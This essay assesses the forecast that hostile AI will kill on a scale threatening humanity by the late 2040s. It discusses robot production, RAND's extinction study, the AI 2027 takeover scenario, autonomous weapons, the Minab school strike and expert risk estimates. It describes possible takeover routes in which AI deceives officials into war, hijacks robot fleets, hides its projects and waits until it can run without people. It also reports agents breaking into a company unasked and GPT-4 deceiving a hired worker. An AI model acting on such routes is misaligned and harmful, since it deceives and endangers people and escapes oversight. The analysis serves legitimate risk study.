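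The evidence on the doubling time is conflicting. IDC's 432 percent growth corresponds to a doubling every five months, but very small markets often grow that fast for a while. IDC expects annual shipments above 750,000 by 2030, and Bank of America expects them to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. Both forecasts imply that shipments will double about once a year. Mature markets grow much more slowly. The number of industrial robots took about seven years to double, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

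A mixture of the two rates may be more realistic. If the stock of 20,000 doubles every year until the end of 2030 and every three years after that, it reaches nine million in 2045. If the later doublings take seven years each, it reaches nine million in 2064. The forecast's fifty years end between 2045 and 2049, so the number of robots alone could determine whether the forecast comes true.

The table counts machines regardless of what they can do. There are already five million industrial robots, and consumers bought about 34 million robots in 2025, mostly for housework. These don't make a takeover likely, because a welding arm can't leave its place and a robot vacuum cleaner can't get past a step. Nine million humanoids with the skills of 2026 wouldn't make one much more likely.

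The number of robots also matters less if one attacker can control many of them. Agibot, a company in Shanghai, made 35 percent of the humanoids IDC counted in the first half of 2026. A system that took over one large maker's software updates might gain control of thousands of robots at once without building any. The same central control could let the maker disable them all at once if it noticed in time.

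### Ways to kill without robots

People have killed millions with weapons, famine and disease, and a machine that could use the same means would not need a body. Analysts usually consider four ways a machine could kill on this scale, and a hostile system could combine them.

Engineered disease worries them most because it spreads by itself, so an attacker would need neither an army nor control of any territory. But a program can only design the disease. Someone has to do the laboratory work, and the paradox applies there too, since robots are still poor at varied work with their hands. For now, a hostile machine would need people to do that work, or laboratories that people have automated for other purposes.

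Hostile machines could also take control of existing weapons or deceive the people who control them. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and a system that convincingly faked signs of an attack might get a government to fire some of them. The danger depends on how much authority over weapons governments leave with people, a choice armies are already making with drones and targeting software.

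A cyberattack could cut off electricity, water or hospital systems. OpenAI's agents showed in July that AI can break into a real company without being asked to, but killing enough people to threaten humanity this way would be much harder. People repair damaged networks, and a long, worldwide power failure would also shut down the computers the attacker runs on. A hostile AI would more plausibly use cyberattacks to get money, information or access for one of the other routes.

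The remaining route is to pay or deceive people. In 2023 OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-4 persuaded a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by pretending to have a visual impairment. The model did not plan this independently, since researchers had set up the task and helped it. The test still showed that someone hired over the Internet may not know who the employer is. A small task split among many workers might look harmless to each of them. A large project would be harder to hide, because it needs equipment, premises and months of work, and anyone involved could become suspicious.

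So hostile machines could have the means to kill even if the best humanoid robots still had trouble with stairs. The popular forecast would then be right about the danger, though wrong to expect it from robots.

### What RAND found each route would require

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined some of these possibilities in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Sociable describes the study's three scenarios, in which AI contributes to human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that no scenario could conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

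The team came closest to ruling out extinction by nuclear war. It thought that even if AI caused the launch of every existing warhead, people would probably be too numerous and widely spread for the explosions, radiation and resulting cold to kill everyone.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A plague that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, some in isolated places. An AI system would therefore have to find the survivors and keep them from recovering. The study assumed that robots would need much more development before they could do this.

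To cause extinction by changing the climate, the system would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases and hide this from people who could shut the factories down. The team thought this was possible, but slow and conspicuous.

In every case, the team concluded, the AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
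- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team could not describe a scenario in which AI would certainly wipe out humanity, but could not rule one out. It also noted that most of the dangers would develop slowly enough for people to respond.

This is useful evidence that extinction is difficult, but the killer-robot scenario requires only killing on a scale that threatens humanity. If machines deliberately started a nuclear war that left a billion survivors, the worst part of the forecast would have come true, even though the war would not meet RAND's standard. The study's first condition, that the system aims at extinction, is also stricter than the argument from instrumental goals requires. In that argument, a system without that aim kills people by taking what they need.

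Critics also object that human analysts cannot list every method a superintelligent system might find. That is a fair reason not to treat three scenarios as a complete survey, but it doesn't justify much confidence that hostile machines would have the means. An unknown method would still require energy, materials and time, and anyone who claims that intelligence can always overcome such limits needs evidence for it.

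### Why the machines in AI 2027 wait

In the best-known recent story of an AI takeover, robots play a secondary part in the killing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains the darker of the scenario's two endings. Misaligned AI systems become superintelligent in 2027, and companies and governments put them in charge of more and more work. In 2028 the systems begin to expand industry rapidly, using robots that build more robots. By 2030 people still formally approve some decisions but have little real power, and the systems use a biological weapon to kill almost everyone.

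Robots would do the work of keeping the machines running after people were gone. Lifland says the systems would wait until their survival without people was almost certain, which corresponds to RAND's condition about running without people. Power stations need repairs, chips wear out, and the factories that make new chips depend on thousands of suppliers, so a system that killed its maintainers in 2026 would soon stop working.

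The story's pace is its least convincing part. The stock of working robots would have to double about every four months to grow from 20,000 at the start of 2028 to nine million at the end of 2030. Agility's new factory can make at most 10,000 robots a year, so building nine million in three years would take 300 such factories. The world's vehicle plants make more than 90 million cars and trucks a year, so industry could handle that volume of machinery if governments let AI systems convert the plants. But each conversion would take time, and the robots would also need skills they now lack.

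Even nine million robots might be too few to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that AI needs. If each worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, they would do the work of about 7.5 million people on eight-hour shifts. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, even with superintelligent planning.

Lifland thinks that misaligned systems could kill people in many ways once they run everything, and the team chose a biological weapon to make the story concrete, not to predict the method. In the other ending, the leading company slows down, its AI turns out to be aligned, and people survive.

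The number of capable robots is therefore a better guide to when machines could do without people than to when they could kill them. A system that plans ahead and needs to keep running has a strong reason not to attack until it can do without people. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chance of success to help the others, which suggests that not every system will put its own survival first.

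## Judging the armed robots that already exist

A machine can kill without being intelligent. A land mine has no computer, yet it can kill whoever steps on it, even decades after a war ends. Armies now have far more capable machines that help them find and attack targets, and campaigners call the most independent ones "killer robots". These weapons matter to the forecast only if they make it easier for machines more intelligent than people to kill on a large scale.

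### Where the last human decision falls

An attack has four steps: finding a possible target, identifying it, selecting it for attack and attacking it. Engineers can automate each step separately, so a weapon can be partly autonomous. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that United Nations guidance defines a weapon as autonomous if it identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention.

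| System | Finds and identifies | Selects | Guides the weapon to the target | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Person, by camera | Person | Person | Firing, or steering into the target |
| Targeting software with a cruise missile | Software and analysts | Software recommends, people approve | Missile | Ordering the strike |
| Drone with last-stage guidance | Person, by camera | Person | Drone | Marking the target |
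| Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars | Drone | Drone | Drone | Launching it over an area |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Gun system | Gun system | Gun system | Switching on automatic mode |

Harpy and the ship's gun are autonomous weapons whose designs are decades old. They need little intelligence because their targets are easy to recognise. A radar gives off a distinctive signal, and few things fly at a warship as fast as a missile does. Telling a soldier from a farmer is much harder, but a weapon doesn't have to do that if its owner treats everyone in an area as an enemy. A photograph in AFP's *No sci-fi joke* (2015) shows a South Korean sentry robot pointing its machine gun at a pretend intruder during a 2006 test.

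A person who supervises an automatic weapon may not control it in practice. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software.

### Scoring the letter of 2015

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), signed by about a thousand researchers and technology executives, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It said that deploying such weapons was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories by the following January.

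This forecast is about what armies could do, so it can be true even if they haven't used the weapons widely. It has no exact deadline, but "not decades" must mean less than twenty years, or before July 2035. A grader can look for the letter's example, an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet set criteria. Harpy already met the letter's definition, so without this example the forecast would have been true before anyone signed.

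The best-known possible case of an armed robot selecting its own targets comes from Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported the next year that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that users could program to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected their own targets in that fighting, or had killed anyone while doing so.

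There is much more evidence from Ukraine, but most of it concerns less autonomous weapons. A pilot flies a small drone by video and marks a vehicle or a trench. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven.

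These drones don't meet the letter's definition, because a person still selects the target. But armies may go on to build drones that select their own targets, because a drone that can't is useless if the enemy starts jamming before the pilot has found anything to mark.

Accounts from November 2026 suggest that a few armies have deployed drones that can strike independently. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say such drones have appeared in a few cases in conflict zones but are not in wide use. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them remotely. The activists have a reason to stress the danger, but their claim is modest and consistent with NPR's account.

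On this evidence, the letter was right about feasibility, with years to spare. Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, told AFP at the time that "we are far from making killer military robots". He was wrong, unless he meant something closer to the machines in films.

The letter's other predictions have done less well so far. It predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap and ubiquitous. Cheap drones are now widespread, but most still have a pilot. The letter also said it was only a matter of time before terrorists and warlords got autonomous weapons. Because that forecast has no date, it can't be proven wrong. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy or build some autonomous weapons.

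Some of the people who signed the letter had much longer forecasts for intelligent robots. Lardner (2015), in *Five things to know about artificial intelligence and its use*, asked several experts about Ava, the cunning humanlike robot in the film *Ex Machina*. They put such a machine at least 25 years away, or 2040 at the earliest. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, thought the software would probably take less than 50 years but the hardware might take 50 to 100, which would mean no Ava before 2065. He could consistently sign a warning about weapons only a few years off because those weapons did not need Ava's abilities.

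### Maven and the school at Minab

The largest known use of AI in war so far involved the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven recommends targets, and people decide whether to attack them. No published account describes it launching a weapon by itself.

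The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and the total reached 13,000 by the end of a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

One of the first day's targets was a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people. Newsweek's count includes 120 children, and Bloomberg's at least 123. The most detailed account comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what they said. The error built up over years:

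1. American databases listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 builders had apparently finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base next door.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
3. Before the war, staff fed the outdated record into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven's output recommended the site for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes.
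4. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records. It is not clear why they thought it would.
5. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were in the air. Those teams had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and the regional command's team had gone from ten people to one.

The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a person with a few minutes to check could have found it.

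Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That can be true even if the officials are right, because software can work as designed while its users trust it to do something it was never meant to do. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, though it is not an admission of fault.

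Much of this remains unconfirmed. In March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked what part Maven had played, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had still not done so by 26 November, although officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what Maven's users saw on their screens, who approved the strike or how long that person had to decide. President Trump at first blamed Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

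Similar disasters happened before AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that operators have very little time to review each target. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer called the problem a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

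Supporters of military AI say that it makes strikes more accurate and spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence for this in early American use of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the system arrived, but this does not show that Maven caused the increase, since commanders may also have ordered more or riskier strikes.

Minab is strong evidence that AI can contribute to a massacre when people rely on it carelessly. People chose the pace, kept the bad records and cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. Nothing in the officials' account suggests that Maven had an aim of its own, so Minab is not evidence of a hostile machine.

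### The talks in Geneva and the case for a ban

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. Before the conference that November, 50 states proposed that experts draft a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

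The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Early on 21 November the delegates reached a compromise under which experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

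American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than AFP's description of it as a ten-year requirement for human control. The Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. A commander could satisfy it by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy, and in March the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as an official programme. At the talks the United States preferred to let each country set its own controls.

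The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, makes the main moral argument for a ban. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology cannot fix this. Anyone who accepts her view should oppose even an autonomous weapon that kills fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths would first want to compare death tolls, but there are no reliable figures.

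The legal dispute is narrower and concerns whether the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia says they do, and most governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. Hinds herself says that the commander remains responsible for an unlawful attack. But a commander must judge in advance whether an attack is lawful, which is hard if the weapon will choose the target an hour later, somewhere the commander can't see.

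The best practical objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Supporters of a ban point to blinding lasers, which governments outlawed in the 1990s before any army had used them in battle. But few armies had much use for those lasers, whereas self-guidance already helps drones get through jamming. Even if some governments cheated, a treaty might discourage large manufacturers from making autonomous weapons and give officers a reason to refuse to use them.

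### Do these weapons bring the killer-robot scenario closer?

If autonomous weapons make the scenario likelier, they do it mainly by giving hostile machines the means to kill.

The most obvious way for a hostile AI system to get armed robots is to steal them. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July, so a far more capable system might break into military ones. Small drones would be of limited use to it, though, because most fly for less than an hour, carry one explosive charge and need people to arm and launch them. If the system captured a million drones and each killed one person, about one in 8,200 of the people alive today would die. That would be among the worst massacres in history, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's survival. A drone that needs no radio link is also hard to take over in flight, although its owner can't call it back. An attacker would do better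 to corrupt the software before launch, or to go after nuclear weapons.

Speed is a more serious concern. If two countries automate their defences, each system could respond to the other's moves before anyone understands what is happening. This could start a war even if neither system were intelligent or hostile. Such a war would fall outside the killer-robot scenario, but it could kill as many people, and the fear of losing it strengthens the arms race that Warwick expected.

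Those who see little connection to the scenario stress that the weapons have a narrow function and that people command them. The first point holds for a drone that tracks a patch of an image, which has no plans and won't gain any from better tracking. The point applies less well to the general-purpose systems that military staff now use alongside such weapons. Torpey describes an episode in which a chatbot wrongly told an American special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. This was an error rather than a deliberate deception, but a hostile system could trick a government into war by supplying false information in the same way.

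Human command is also weaker protection than it sounds. At Minab, people had the authority to stop the strike but did not use it. Human approval protects against a deceptive machine only if the approver has independent information and enough time to examine it. Both were scarce on the first day of the war.

The armed robots of 2026 probably raise the chance of the killer-robot scenario only slightly, but raise the chance of massacres by people or accidental wars a good deal more. The killer-robot scenario would become more likely if governments let general-purpose AI order attacks, especially with nuclear weapons. A rule that a person must select every target would not stop a superintelligent system that could deceive that person. But the system would have to deceive many people repeatedly, whereas without the rule it might only need to break into a network.

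## Putting a probability on the whole forecast

People have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in two main ways. Some ask many experts and report the typical answer. Others split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those chances together. The results run from well under 1 percent to more than 70 percent, partly because people disagree and partly because the estimates cover different events and periods.

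The popular forecast is that the killer-robot scenario will happen by the late 2040s. Most published probability estimates cover broader outcomes, such as any permanent loss of human power, and many extend to 2070 or 2100.

### How wording changes researchers' answers

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. The best-known question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among those who answered, the median estimate was 5 percent.

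The question had no deadline and left open who would be to blame. A researcher who expected terrorists to kill everyone in 2300 with a virus designed by AI could have included that in their answer, though it doesn't involve hostile machines.

Other respondents got a version that named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10 percent, twice the median for the version that named no cause. The two medians can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and one way can't be more probable than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

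Wording made an even larger difference to the dates. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50 percent date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart. People can therefore use the same survey to defend Warwick, whose publisher's range ends in 2047, or to refute Moravec's sentence about jobs by citing 2116. Both dates were also much earlier than those from the 2022 survey a year before, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

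Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined because he thought many of the questions were alarmist. For some questions, respondents had to assume that human-level machines will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the extinction questions didn't specify a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, leaving junior researchers and those keen to be heard to answer them.

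About 20,000 people received an invitation, and only about 14 percent took part. The missing answers could therefore change the median, but nobody knows in which direction. Van Erven's complaint is hard to reconcile with the results, since the version of the question that named a mechanism produced the higher figure. Dietterich's strongest point is that most respondents probably did no careful risk analysis before answering. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a concern.

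The survey is better evidence for that than for any exact percentage. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad ones.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text in which people discuss these figures, so their answers should not count as independent estimates.

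### Choosing whom to ask

People who work on preventing such disasters gave a much higher estimate. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so these figures also include the risk from nuclear war and natural pandemics.

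The same people expected AI to advance quickly, with a median date of 2033 for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. Human-level meant that AI could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those jobs include a good deal of physical work, which several respondents said made their dates later.

Both results reflect who attended. People who think extinction very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing it, and those who expect human-level AI in 2090 have less reason to work on its dangers now. The attendees may still be right, and they have spent more time on the arguments than most AI researchers have. In a separate survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning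 the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to seek them out.

Instead of asking for a probability, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question for *What are AI researchers worried about?*: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and Karanam gives the full count in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), other misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent, the alignment and control of AI for 4.0 percent, and human disempowerment for 1.0 percent.

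The answers support the conclusion that extinction is rarely AI researchers' *main* concern, which is narrower than Karanam's conclusion that they are not especially concerned about it. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and gives AI a 5 percent chance of ending humanity may well name misinformation as the main concern. UCL's result could have been the same even if all 4,000 researchers agreed with the AI Impacts median. O'Donovan and colleagues do have good evidence that the public debate gives extinction more prominence than most researchers would.

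Surveys about policy are even harder to turn into a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of the American national security practitioners surveyed put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe already at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. But people differ in how much risk they will accept, so one researcher may want to stop at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe while another would carry on at 10 percent.

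Expert surveys that ask for probabilities can still be hard to reconcile. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more. The risks overlap, but the experts also gave a one-in-five chance to a single category, AI that gains dangerous weapons abilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions.

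A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how well people predict, was much less worried, even about a far smaller disaster. Its members gave no more than a one-in-four chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. It is hard to believe that deaths in the millions are nearly as likely as deaths in the dozens. One possible explanation is that experts who rate a long list of dangers one by one do not add up their answers.

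### Forecasters against specialists

The same institute had already run the most thorough attempt to settle such disagreements, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease or extinction risk in general. They estimated various risks to humanity, first alone and then in teams that exchanged arguments for months.

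The superforecasters' median probability for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI specialists' was 3 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2 and 12 percent. Individual estimates of extinction varied far more, from about one in a million to 37 percent, even excluding the highest and lowest 5 percent of estimates. Few participants changed their minds after extensive discussion.

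Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance by the end of 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

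This is a reason to trust the specialists more about when AI will reach a given ability, but a weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on what the machines do and how people respond. The institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and the long-run risk they expected.

In a 2023 follow-up, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them discuss the subject for about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. These medians differed by a factor of more than 150, even though both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important intellectual work by then.

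The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has made the estimates closest to the popular forecast. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks.

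| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similar loss of power | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 1% |
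| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 5% |

The 2050 deadline nearly matches the fifty-year span of the 1990s forecasts, and the death of a tenth of humanity is a fair reading of "a scale that threatens humanity". The event can include people using AI as a weapon, so the panel's figures are, if anything, too high for a forecast about machines that act on their own. The same experts gave probabilities by 2100 of 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, so half of the risk they estimated for the century falls before 2050.

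To combine the two worlds, we need to know how likely each one is. In an earlier round, the institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out that predicting how other people will vote is different from estimating that probability.

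AI has advanced quickly since then in mathematics and programming, but the rapid scenario also needs robots as good as the best people by 2030, which looks unlikely. If each world is equally likely, the panel's figures average 3 percent by 2050. This panel has also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a hard programming test on which the median expert expected the best score to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33 percent on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

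### Personal estimates in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists his estimate alongside older ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has said as much as 20 percent. Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which is not the same as extinction.

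Other researchers give higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about a 50 percent chance that AI more intelligent than people will kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay by a mathematician, mentions a reported figure of 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down.

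These estimates are the opinions of informed people, but nobody can check the reasoning behind a single number, and reporters quote the striking ones. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) acknowledges that he is "not claiming precision" and writes that 50 percent expresses how many basic questions remain unresolved.

Uncertainty alone doesn't lead to 50 percent, however. Someone who knows nothing could divide the future into "everyone dies" and "people survive" and give each half, or divide it into extinction, a lesser catastrophe, a disappointment and a success and give each a quarter. Irving has other reasons for his figure, including his view of what superintelligent systems could do, and the figure is only as good as those reasons.

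Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to compare with the others because it has a deadline. Extinction by 2036 would fall within the fifty years, so anyone who accepts his figure should give the killer-robot scenario a chance of about 10 percent or more, unless they expect the extinction to come from people misusing AI. That is at least twice what the institute's median expert gave for a less severe event by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger knows more about Anthropic's unreleased models than most of the panel does, but he also works among people who share his concerns, while the panel includes economists and forecasters who don't.

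### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not it kills everyone. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

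| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
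| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent.

AI has advanced so much since 2021 that 65 percent now looks too low for the first step. Raising it to 95 percent and leaving everything else unchanged gives

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.075

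or about 7.5 percent. Even complete certainty about the first step would give only 7.9 percent. News that human-level AI is coming sooner therefore changes this estimate much less than one might expect. Most of the doubt was always about alignment and control.

But the expert panel thought that rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely, while the change to Carlsmith's first step multiplies his result by only about one and a half. The panel wrote that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, which would make the later steps more probable too. An early date therefore matters mainly if it leaves people less prepared. If the shortage of time also raises Carlsmith's third and fifth steps from 40 to 60 percent, the product rises to 17 percent.

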